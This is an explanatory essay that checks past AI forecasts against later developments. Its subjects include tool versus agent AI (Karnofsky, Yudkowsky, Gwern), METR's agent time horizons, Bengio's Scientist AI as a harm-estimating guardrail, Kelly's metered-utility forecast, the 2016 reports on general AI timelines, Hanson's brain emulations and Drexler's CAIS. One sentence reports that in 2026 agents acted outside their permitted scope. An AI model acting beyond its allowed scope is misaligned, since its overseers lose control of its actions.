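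The examples refute Karnofsky's statement that practically all software usually runs as a tool, but they are weaker evidence against his explanation. A fuel controller acts without permission, but only within a small range that engineers have tested, which fits his claim that people hand over control once they are confident of the result. The two men's forecasts differ most clearly for systems that are useful but still hard to predict.

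### Gwern on economics and learning

The writer Gwern Branwen developed the case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he has since updated. He gave one argument about competition and another about intelligence.

The argument about competition starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human checking takes a fraction f of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

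1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/f. A trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can therefore never become more than twice as fast. In an invented example from office work, a job has 100 steps, and each takes the AI 6 seconds to do and a person 30 seconds to approve. The job takes an hour, including 50 minutes of approval. A faster AI can save at most 10 minutes, while dropping the approvals saves 50.

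Gwern's other economic premise was that customers want results. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are a substitute for arriving. He concluded from the two premises that people will systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Drexler later claimed the opposite, that general agents offer no compelling value. Gwern allowed that law, or fear of rare disasters, might slow or stop the shift to agents.

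Karnofsky's best historical example was "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games. The partnership Karnofsky described did exist in chess, but the person's contribution kept shrinking.

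Gwern's argument about intelligence is that the best agent will at least equal the best tool, even at answering questions, and will probably be better. Gwern reasoned that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. Because making those choices well is itself a problem of choosing actions, the methods that train agents can also improve learning. Gwern added that an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate.

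The last premise resembles the simple mathematical fact that the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. Gwern noted that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. The mathematical fact also concerns the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which kind developers will get working first.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same theme, raises a different difficulty. If a tool has to find the best plan using its owner's resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. An owner who follows that advice could end up with an agent without meaning to build one.

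### 2020 to 2022: models that answered questions

The early language models fit Karnofsky's idea of tool AI. GPT-3 took a request and returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. Few products then let a model take a series of actions in the world. This would have surprised a reader who believed Yudkowsky in 2012 more than one who believed Karnofsky.

Karnofsky's forecast about the order of development was correct, but his description of the technology was wrong. GPT-3 resembled his tool mainly on the surface. It continued a text, whereas his tool would list possible actions, score them and display the likely results of the best one. When a user asked GPT-3 for its reasons, it produced more text, which might have had little to do with how it got the answer. Karnofsky also expected people to work out the human method of prediction and write it down, but no one had done so. The developers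 got a general model whose workings they did not understand.

GPT-3 was some evidence against Gwern's argument that AI systems learn better when they can act. It learned from a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read or trying anything out, yet it was more general than earlier systems that had learned by acting. Gwern's essay counts some operations inside a network as actions, including attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. GPT-3 uses attention, but if that is enough to make it an agent, almost every language model is one, and the claim that agents will be more intelligent becomes nearly impossible to refute.

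Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This supports Gwern, though the models still start by learning to predict ordinary text. His claim that agents will learn better than tools is unresolved, because nobody has trained the best possible version of each with equal resources.

GPT-3 also changed Gwern's view of the danger that a tool could contain an agent-like process. He had thought it mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Karnofsky had assumed that a program would have no drive to act unless someone wrote one in. But a model trained on human writing learns to continue stories, plans and arguments by people who want things, so its developers can't rule out agent-like behaviour just because they didn't program it.

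### From 2023: the same models with tools and long tasks

From 2023, developers connected language models to web browsers, programming environments and other software, and let them take many steps in a row. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task these agents can finish. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them, and it runs each AI system six times on every task.

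A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, which can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals the model's horizon h, p is 1/2. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

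GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. The newer figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even the bottom of that interval is about 145 times GPT-4's horizon. METR corrected a statistical mistake between the two dates, but the effect was far too small to explain the difference.

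Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so these hours don't measure how long an agent can work unattended. Nor does a 16-hour horizon mean that a model can replace two days of an employee's work. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of each task, like a new contractor, and a regular employee would often be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. METR found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring considers the whole quality of the work, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ enormously.

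METR's measurements show that agents became far more capable, at least with software. There is also survey evidence that companies use them. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people how far their organizations had got with various kinds of AI. Among organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in one or more business functions rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Among smaller organizations, it stayed at about 22%.

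In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". A company can have such a system and still require an employee to approve the important steps, so the figures probably overstate how much work agents do without approval. The figures also measure use rather than benefit, and the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit hardly changed.

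Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default has partly held. Tools came first, and in mid-2026 more companies had chatbots in wide use than agents. But large firms were adopting agents quickly, as Yudkowsky and Gwern would have expected, and the economic argument for agents has held so far. Nobody has built an AGI in Karnofsky's sense, so it is still unknown whether one would be a tool.

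Karnofsky's explanation has done worse than his forecast, and it has failed for the systems built so far. He expected people to give software the ability to act only once they were very confident it was safe. But in 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had acted outside their permitted scope, so companies had handed over control before they had that confidence.

### One model as both tool and agent

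Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a tool could easily be turned into an agent by a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly asked it for the best next step and carried it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. Today's agents work in roughly this way. METR, for example, tests a model by combining it with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and repeatedly feeds the results of its outputs back to it. Without the scaffold, the same model can answer questions in a chat window.

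The claim that tools and agents are different kinds of model has therefore failed, but Karnofsky did not quite make that claim. He wrote that some programs had an "agent mode", such as Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could also display a list of candidate answers with scores. He placed the difference in the program's last instruction. One model can now easily act as both a tool and an agent, which supports him and also Yudkowsky, who wrote that the insides of an adviser and an agent "would look a lot more similar than the outsides".

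This similarity weakens the safety argument. If a tool needs only a simple outer program to become an agent, its safety depends on nobody with access to the model, now or later, writing that program. Karnofsky anticipated a similar risk when he recommended security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. But he thought such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and he did not expect agents to become an ordinary product.

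Long tasks raise a further problem for Karnofsky's two-step design, in which the program finishes calculating before anyone acts on the result. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults. No program could display the whole plan in advance, because the later steps depend on what the earlier ones uncover, so considering actions can be separated from executing them only one step at a time. A person could still approve every repair, and the system would remain a tool, but the delays in Gwern's argument would return. Karnofsky had said he was not highly confident that intelligence always separates considering actions from executing them.

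A user can let an agent read files freely but require approval before it deletes one. The words "tool" and "agent" are most useful for the two ends of this range of autonomy. RAND, a policy research organization, uses them this way in an economic model with two extreme scenarios: a "Tool World" where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World" where AI systems can work unsupervised, do tasks at least as well as people, and copy themselves.

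### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revived the idea of an AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would have two main parts. One would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would learn to explain what people write and do, whereas ordinary language models learn to imitate or please people. Karnofsky's tool looked for the action with the highest score, but Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate what is true.

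Bengio and colleagues recommend Scientist AI but do not predict that companies will choose it, so the spread of agents is not evidence against their proposal. They are responding to the leading companies' work on increasingly autonomous agents, which they consider dangerous. Karnofsky could present tool AI as the natural continuation of ordinary software, whereas Scientist AI would be a departure from what the industry is doing.

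The paper also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This partly answers Gwern's economic objection, because an automatic check could be much faster than a human one and a company could keep its agents. Yudkowsky's objection about safety is harder to answer, because somebody still has to define harm precisely enough for the system to estimate it, and make sure its estimates remain reliable when a very capable agent proposes something new.

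## Forecasts of AI as a metered utility and of decades of narrow AI

The arguments about local takeoff and tool AI took place mostly among people who already worried about very advanced AI. Outside that group, many people expected bounded, useful AI simply because they saw it around them. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, gave a commercial version of this expectation in a 2014 *Wired* essay, *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*. Two reports followed in the autumn of 2016. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* was the first report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gave the Obama White House's view.

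### Kelly's comparison with electricity

Kelly compared future AI to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet and charges customers for what they use. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a blogger who shared this view, quotes Kelly's description of "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". Kelly expected people to find this utility boring and to notice it only when it failed. insideHPC's *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a later talk in which Kelly imagined a farmer adding electric power to a hand pump, then AI from a grid to make the pump smart.

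This comparison contains three forecasts that could be right or wrong independently: suppliers will sell AI over a network and charge by usage, most AI will be hidden inside other products, and businesses will create value by adding AI to things they already sell.

### Paying by the token

The forecast about metering has held so far. Companies that train models sell access to them through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The meter counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output usually costs more than input, because a model can read a prompt largely in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. The cost of a request in dollars is

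(n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out) / 1,000,000,

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and p_in and p_out are the prices per million.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer asks GPT-5 to summarize a 30,000-word report in 600 words. The report is about 40,000 tokens and costs 5 cents to read. The summary is about 800 tokens and costs 0.8 cents, so the job costs about 6 cents. The model may also write reasoning that the customer never sees, which OpenAI bills as output. If it used 5,000 tokens for this, the bill would nearly double.

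Running AI on a hard problem can cost much more than the problem's length suggests. In 2026 ARC Prize, which tests AI on abstract visual puzzles, verified a score of 98% on its original test for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

Kelly wrote that his utility would supply "as much IQ as you want but no more than you need", which was a very good guess. Developers now sell larger and smaller models at different prices, and many let customers choose how much reasoning a model does.

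The comparison with electricity is looser in other ways. A kilowatt-hour is the same from every supplier, but a token from one model may be worth far more than a token from another, so customers can't choose a supplier on price per token alone. Many people also aren't charged by the token. They pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot, or use a free version, up to some limit. And anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model without buying access from its developer.

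### An invisible utility and a visible assistant

Kelly's forecast that AI would be almost invisible has partly held. The National Science and Technology Council listed trip planning, shopping recommendations and ad targeting among the services that already relied on narrow AI in 2016, and most people who use such services probably don't think of them as AI. But people go to the best-known AI product, ChatGPT, by name and ask it about almost anything. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one for every seven people in the world.

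Kelly was unusual in giving one of his forecasts a number and a deadline. He wrote that within ten years, 99 percent of the AI that people interacted with "directly or indirectly" would be specialists. The deadline passed in 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for nearly two years, but the word "indirectly" makes the forecast hard to refute. For a hypothetical person who encounters 297 spam filters, rankings and recommendations in a day and asks a chatbot three questions, specialists account for 99 percent of encounters, although the chatbot may be the only AI the person remembers using. Nobody has made such a count for the whole population, so the forecast is unresolved.

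Kelly's reason for expecting specialists has failed, at least for language models. He thought a humanlike mind would be a liability in a working machine. He wanted a self-driving car to concentrate on the road, and a medical AI never to wonder whether it should have majored in English. But broad knowledge does not seem to distract a general model. It can discuss novels with one user and symptoms with another, because each user's prompt largely determines which of its abilities it uses.

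But Kelly expected the suppliers to be general-purpose. Business Standard's *Our machine masters*, a reprint of a 2014 *New York Times* column about his essay, quotes his forecast of "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences". He seems to have imagined these few suppliers behind many specialized products, which is closer to the market of 2026 than his 99 percent figure suggests.

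The oligarchy forecast has partly held. The leading models are general and run mostly in large data centers, but more than three companies compete to make them. Kelly also expected a company with many users to collect more data, improve faster and overwhelm any newcomer. OpenAI and Anthropic both started after he wrote this and became leading developers despite Google's head start in users and data.

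Kelly expected the value to come from adding AI to existing things, and wrote that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups were easy to forecast: "Take X and add AI." Large companies were already doing this. The National Science and Technology Council quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in 2016 that his company was applying machine learning across all its products, including search, advertising and YouTube. It is still unclear whether such additions create most of the value, since McKinsey's survey found little change in reported effects on profit. ChatGPT, however, is a new kind of product, with no obvious older product to which OpenAI added AI.

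### The Stanford panel's picture of 2030

The Stanford study's standing committee asked 17 experts to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. They covered eight areas, including transport, home robots, healthcare and education. The committee expected later readers to check the results and hoped the report would be useful for its failures as well as its successes.

The panel wrote that existing AI technologies were "highly tailored to particular tasks" and that each application typically took years of specialized research. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. The panel also forecast large increases in the use of AI "in similarly targeted applications".

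That forecast has partly held. By 2021, when a second panel reported, AI had moved out of research labs, according to Brown University (2021), and many of the new uses were specialized. But developers no longer need years of separate research for each use, since they can often start from a general model. A general assistant also doesn't fit naturally into any of the first panel's eight areas, because the same person may use it for homework, medical questions and office work.

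On transport, the panel wrote that self-driving would "soon be commonplace". AI100's *Transportation (Annotated)*, the study's chapter on the subject, adds that it might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public. Self-driving did not become commonplace soon, on any ordinary reading of the word. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and a few other American cities. This was a success for a specialized system, but it came nine years after the report, and most Americans still had no such service where they lived. The service has so far spread gradually, city by city.

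The panel's larger claims about transport will remain unresolved until 2030. It expected people in cities to own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. Living further from work would make traffic jams harder to eliminate, because longer journeys put more traffic on the roads unless passengers share cars or the cars use road space much more efficiently.

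The panel also thought self-driving cars would strongly influence the public's view of AI, because they would be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body. Chatbots reached the public before self-driving cars did, and reached far more people.

Home robots in 2016 were mainly vacuum cleaners. In *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected home robots to improve as phone chips and 3D sensors became cheaper and as robots in different homes shared data over the internet. They thought research on robot arms would become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025". They noted that startups building home robots at the time were concentrating on social interaction.

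Five years later, that description still fit at least one prominent product. In the second panel's report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) described in-home sensors and robots as "on the rise" and gave ElliQ, a device that people talk to, as an example. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores, but planned for its staff to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

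The forecast about robot arms is unresolved, because it was so hesitant and because taking orders for a robot does not show that it can do housework alone. The panel has been right so far in its more general forecast that technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery would confine commercial robots to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future".

### General AI "at least decades" away

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, made the most explicit claim about timing. It reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and its technology committee agreed. The covering letter was more exact, calling broad intelligence at or above the human level "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so that forecast is unresolved.

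The evidence in the report was less settled than this wording suggests. A note gives expert dates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere the Council cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. A respondent who gave exactly 50%, spread evenly over the 24 years from 2016, would put the probability by 2036 at 20/24 × 50%, or about 42%, which few people would call very unlikely. The Council also warned that, in one large review of technology forecasts, those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

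The Council's reasoning has held up worse than its date. It argued that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each apparently needing its own methods, so that nobody could feasibly generalize the solution to one of them. GPT-3 undercut that argument four years later. The Council had also asked researchers how the government might recognize that general AI was approaching, and they suggested three kinds of milestone:

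- A single system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- A single method works for applications that used to need several.
- Learning transfers between tasks, so that a model trained to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Language models now transfer what they learn in this way, and developers use the transformer for text, speech and images. General models also handle many loosely defined tasks on a computer, though no robot yet cleans a house as well as a person. By these milestones, the field moved a long way towards general AI within a decade. That progress makes the Council's forecast seem less likely to come true than it did in 2016, but doesn't refute it.

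Forecasters still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site open to the public, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

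The condition matters when comparing these dates, because a forecaster who shared the median expert's views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). However, the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Differences in definition also explain much of the gap. The Institute requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Council required intelligent behaviour "at least as advanced as a person" across all cognitive tasks, but didn't specify whether the person was average or expert. The stricter Metaculus question includes a physical test, assembling a model car, so a program that did every office job perfectly could still fail.

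People can therefore agree about what a system does and disagree about whether it is general AI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran the headline "AGI has arrived" and reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed it. The Council's wording can't settle such a dispute because it includes neither a list of the tasks nor a limit on how many failures a general system may have. The Council's "at least decades" will have been wrong if general AI, by Metaculus's definitions, arrives on either of that site's dates, but right if the Institute's stricter kind arrives around 2050.

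## Hanson's forecast that brain emulations would arrive first

In the 2008 debate, Hanson called brain emulation the AI scenario he understood best. His later book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), assumes that emulations, or ems, would become cheap, and uses ordinary economics and social science to work out what kind of society they would form. His forecast that ems would come before other human-level AI needs to be judged separately, because it could be wrong even if his account of their economy is sound.

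### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson explained the idea in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to use an old program on a new computer can watch what it does and write a new program that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. Hanson wanted to treat the brain as the old program, which an emulator could run even if nobody understood it.

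This would take three technologies, none of them good enough yet:

- a scan that records the cells and connections of a particular brain in enough spatial and chemical detail
- a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones
- computers cheap enough to run all the cell models together

To build a brain emulation, researchers would have to understand individual cells, but not how billions of them produce a thought. A good enough emulation would respond to the world much as the original person would, so an employer could talk to it and persuade it to work.

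### Hanson's reasons and dates

In 2008 Hanson accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. He guessed that brain emulation would come first, because trend projections suggested it would take "about two to six decades", or until some time between 2028 and 2068. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* paraphrases him as calling emulations "marginally more likely" to win. His own words, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, were that he and Yudkowsky "disagree modestly" about the chances, which describes the gap between their opinions. He gave no probability for either technology.

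Hanson later supported his view that AI was progressing slowly with an informal survey, described in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked a few researchers with twenty years' experience in one branch of AI how far that branch had moved towards human ability in that time. They estimated about 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go. The calculation depends on steady progress, and AI has advanced much faster since GPT-3.

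By 2016 Hanson was bolder in predicting that ems would arrive first. He wrote in *The Age of Em* that other kinds of AI would be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrived, and that the em economy would double many times before other AI caught up. He expected ems "within roughly a century or so". But he did not claim that his whole scenario was likely. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a 1% chance, and in the book he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future.

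Hanson later raised the 5% figure to 80% in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He expected ordinary software to improve gradually, through many separate tools, leaving plenty of work for ems when they arrived. General models weaken this argument, because a single trained network now does many jobs that he expected to need different tools. Hanson offered to bet that ems would earn more than "X%" of world income within the first "D" doublings of the economy after they became as cheap as a typical worker, but he did not give values for X or D.

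After GPT-3, Hanson still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that ems were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150. Since he counted ems as one form such AI might take, he now expected them later than he had in 2008 or 2016.

### What researchers have mapped

In 1986 researchers published the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly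 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

Mapping neurons has become far cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the worm's connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse's brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

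A connectome is not a working emulation, because it leaves out most of what determines how the brain behaves. In a very simple model, the activity x of neuron i at the next moment is

x_i(t + 1) = φ_i(Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)).

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and φ_i is the function that turns neuron i's total input into its output. The connectome shows which w_ij are not zero. But electron microscopes reveal little about the chemical transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine how strong each connection is and how easily each neuron fires. Connections also change as an animal learns, and chemicals such as hormones can alter the behaviour of whole circuits.

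Researchers can estimate some of the missing values by recording a living brain before they map it, since mapping destroys the brain. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos and then mapped the same tissue, but Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare. Nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

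An emulation can lag decades behind a map of the brain. Forty years after the connectome of the worm C. elegans appeared, models can reproduce some of its behaviours, but sceptics can still point to the lack of a convincing digital worm, according to an essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report website. They also cite the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent's brain. Several of its goals proved harder to reach than expected.

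Computing power now looks like the least of the three problems. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data. This affects another of Hanson's forecasts, which depended on which technology arrived last. If cheap computers arrived last, he expected a broad transition that people could see coming. If scans or cell models arrived last, he expected fewer people to take part at first, and late cell models would also make the change a surprise.

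The same summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades". The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064, which it attributes to the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

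### Is "ems first" wrong yet?

The date of 2064 falls within the range Hanson gave in 2008, so his forecast for emulation itself may prove quite accurate. His larger mistake was underestimating competing approaches to AI. General models already do paid work in many occupations, but nobody has emulated a fly's brain.

The forecast that ems will come first is still unresolved, because people disagree about whether any AI has reached human level. No general model yet meets the demanding standard in Hanson's book, which was machines "smart enough to substitute wholesale for human workers". But for ems to arrive first now, AI would probably have to stall for decades. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who used a strict definition of AGI, gave a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives this century, 14 years before the 2064 estimate for ems.

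Hanson's 2008 comparison was with AI written by hand, whereas developers train general models. That difference could defend his wording but not his forecast, because he later made the same comparison with language models. Learning from human writing doesn't make language models crude emulations either, since an emulation has to produce the person's behaviour by the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out.

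Neuroscience has made more progress toward ems than *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recognized when it judged that they looked as distant in 2023 as they had in 2008. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons as they could in 2008, and AI has helped by tracing neurons in microscope images. If AI keeps speeding up this work, ems might arrive soon after human-level AI, and partly because of it.

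### The economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined billions or perhaps trillions of ems, most of them copied from the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a person, do office work in virtual reality, and earn barely enough to cover its hardware. The economy would double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two.

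Hanson's evidence for such fast growth is partly historical. The number of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 1,000 years, while industrial output doubles about every 15 years. By his count, the growth rate doubled six to eight times in each transition, a 64- to 256-fold increase. Another increase of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson admitted that this pattern came from "only a few data points".

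Hanson also pointed out that a typical factory needs only a few months to make goods worth as much as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could double in a few months too. But factories can't make workers, who take decades to grow up. Brain emulations would remove this limit, because making another one only takes more hardware.

This part of Hanson's book could come true without ems, because neither argument for it depends on them. The historical pattern is not tied to any particular technology, and the factory argument applies to any machine that can replace a worker. Hanson accepted this after GPT-3, when he predicted similar growth from any human-level AI as cheap to rent as a person.

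A critique on the economics site Econlib (2016) argued that the world economy will never double even once a year, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. The dispute depends on the word "everything" in the factory argument. If factories still need something whose supply grows slowly, such as building permits or a scarce metal, that shortage will increasingly limit the growth of everything else. The growth forecast is unresolved because today's models can replace people in only some of their work.

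Hanson's forecast of low wages also applies to other minds that can be copied. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, making another is profitable, and the extra copies push the wage down. Hanson thought almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware once employers could choose among a thousand scanned people. The forecast depends on competition, which he assumed, because a company that owned the only good original could make fewer copies and charge more.

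Much of the rest of Hanson's forecast depends on the AIs being emulated human brains. His ems want friends and leisure, fear the theft of their minds, and become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. He derived these details from human psychology, and there is no reason to expect them in a general model.

### A thousand originals and a handful of models

Hanson expected emulations to be copied from only a few originals, because copying an excellent worker costs about the same as copying a mediocre one, so employers would copy the best. Similarly, a handful of leading general models now do a large share of the work, and each runs in many copies at once. Hanson also noted that one emulation could train for a job and then split into many trained copies, which spreads the cost of training. Developers likewise train a model once and use it for millions of customers.

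Hanson expected most emulations at any moment to be "spurs", short-lived copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire. A session with a language model is a little like this, since each one starts from the same weights and usually stops when the task is done. But unlike a model, which starts with its training and whatever the user provides, a spur would have a lifetime of memories, including why it had agreed to the task.

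In another Econlib critique from 2016, the writer asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, such as humble workaholics with little personal life. The writer thought that if they did, most of Hanson's details about em society would be wrong. General models resemble these robot-like workers more than they resemble Hanson's lively ems, because developers deliberately train the models to be obliging assistants.

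Copying only a few people could also concentrate power. In the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that the first em project might copy a few people with a shared ideology, creating millions of workers with the same aims. Hanson replied that companies would choose people mainly for their sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight. His reply applies less well to general models, because copies of a model keep the same weights however people use them, while ems would grow apart as they had different experiences.

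The comparison fails in other ways. An em could do the original person's job from the start, including the parts nobody had written down, while general models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Hanson also assumed that brains would be too complex to redesign, so a good original would stay valuable through a subjective career of a century or so, whereas developers replace their models within months. Most ems in the book earn wages, however low, and share in the wealth of their "clan" (all the copies of one person), but the revenue from a general model goes to its developer.

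## Drexler's forecast of many specialized AI services

Hanson's ems would have been general workers from the start, because each would copy a person who could learn many jobs. Drexler thought AI could cover the same range of work without any single system doing so. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), people would use a growing collection of systems, most of which did limited jobs.

Drexler argued against writers who pictured advanced AI as an artificial mind with its own goals. He thought this picture came naturally because the only high-level intelligence people knew was human. But evolution produced minds to guide animals through life, whereas companies develop AI for tasks such as translating documents or steering cars. He therefore started from what AI systems do for people and how developers produce them, and left open how they work internally.

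Drexler's test of general AI depends only on results. A coordinated pool of systems would pass if together they could do research in physics and medicine, discuss a customer's wishes, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI. He wrote that the C in CAIS (comprehensive) was effectively equivalent to the G in AGI (general). CAIS and AGI would therefore have the same abilities, and his forecast is about how developers would organize them.

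### How narrow systems would add up

Drexler modelled his forecast on how large companies divide work. At a chemical manufacturer, different specialists learn organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and at the same time, so nobody has to master them all. The managers who coordinate these specialists need only a little of what each one knows. Drexler expected machine learning to benefit from the same division of labour, since knowing more chemistry does little to help a system that handles the accounts.

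Drexler also gave an example of specialization within a single neural network. In a 2017 translation system, one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts started with the same design but came to specialize in different features of text during training. Drexler thought the incentive to divide work this way could only grow as AI took on broader and less closely related tasks.

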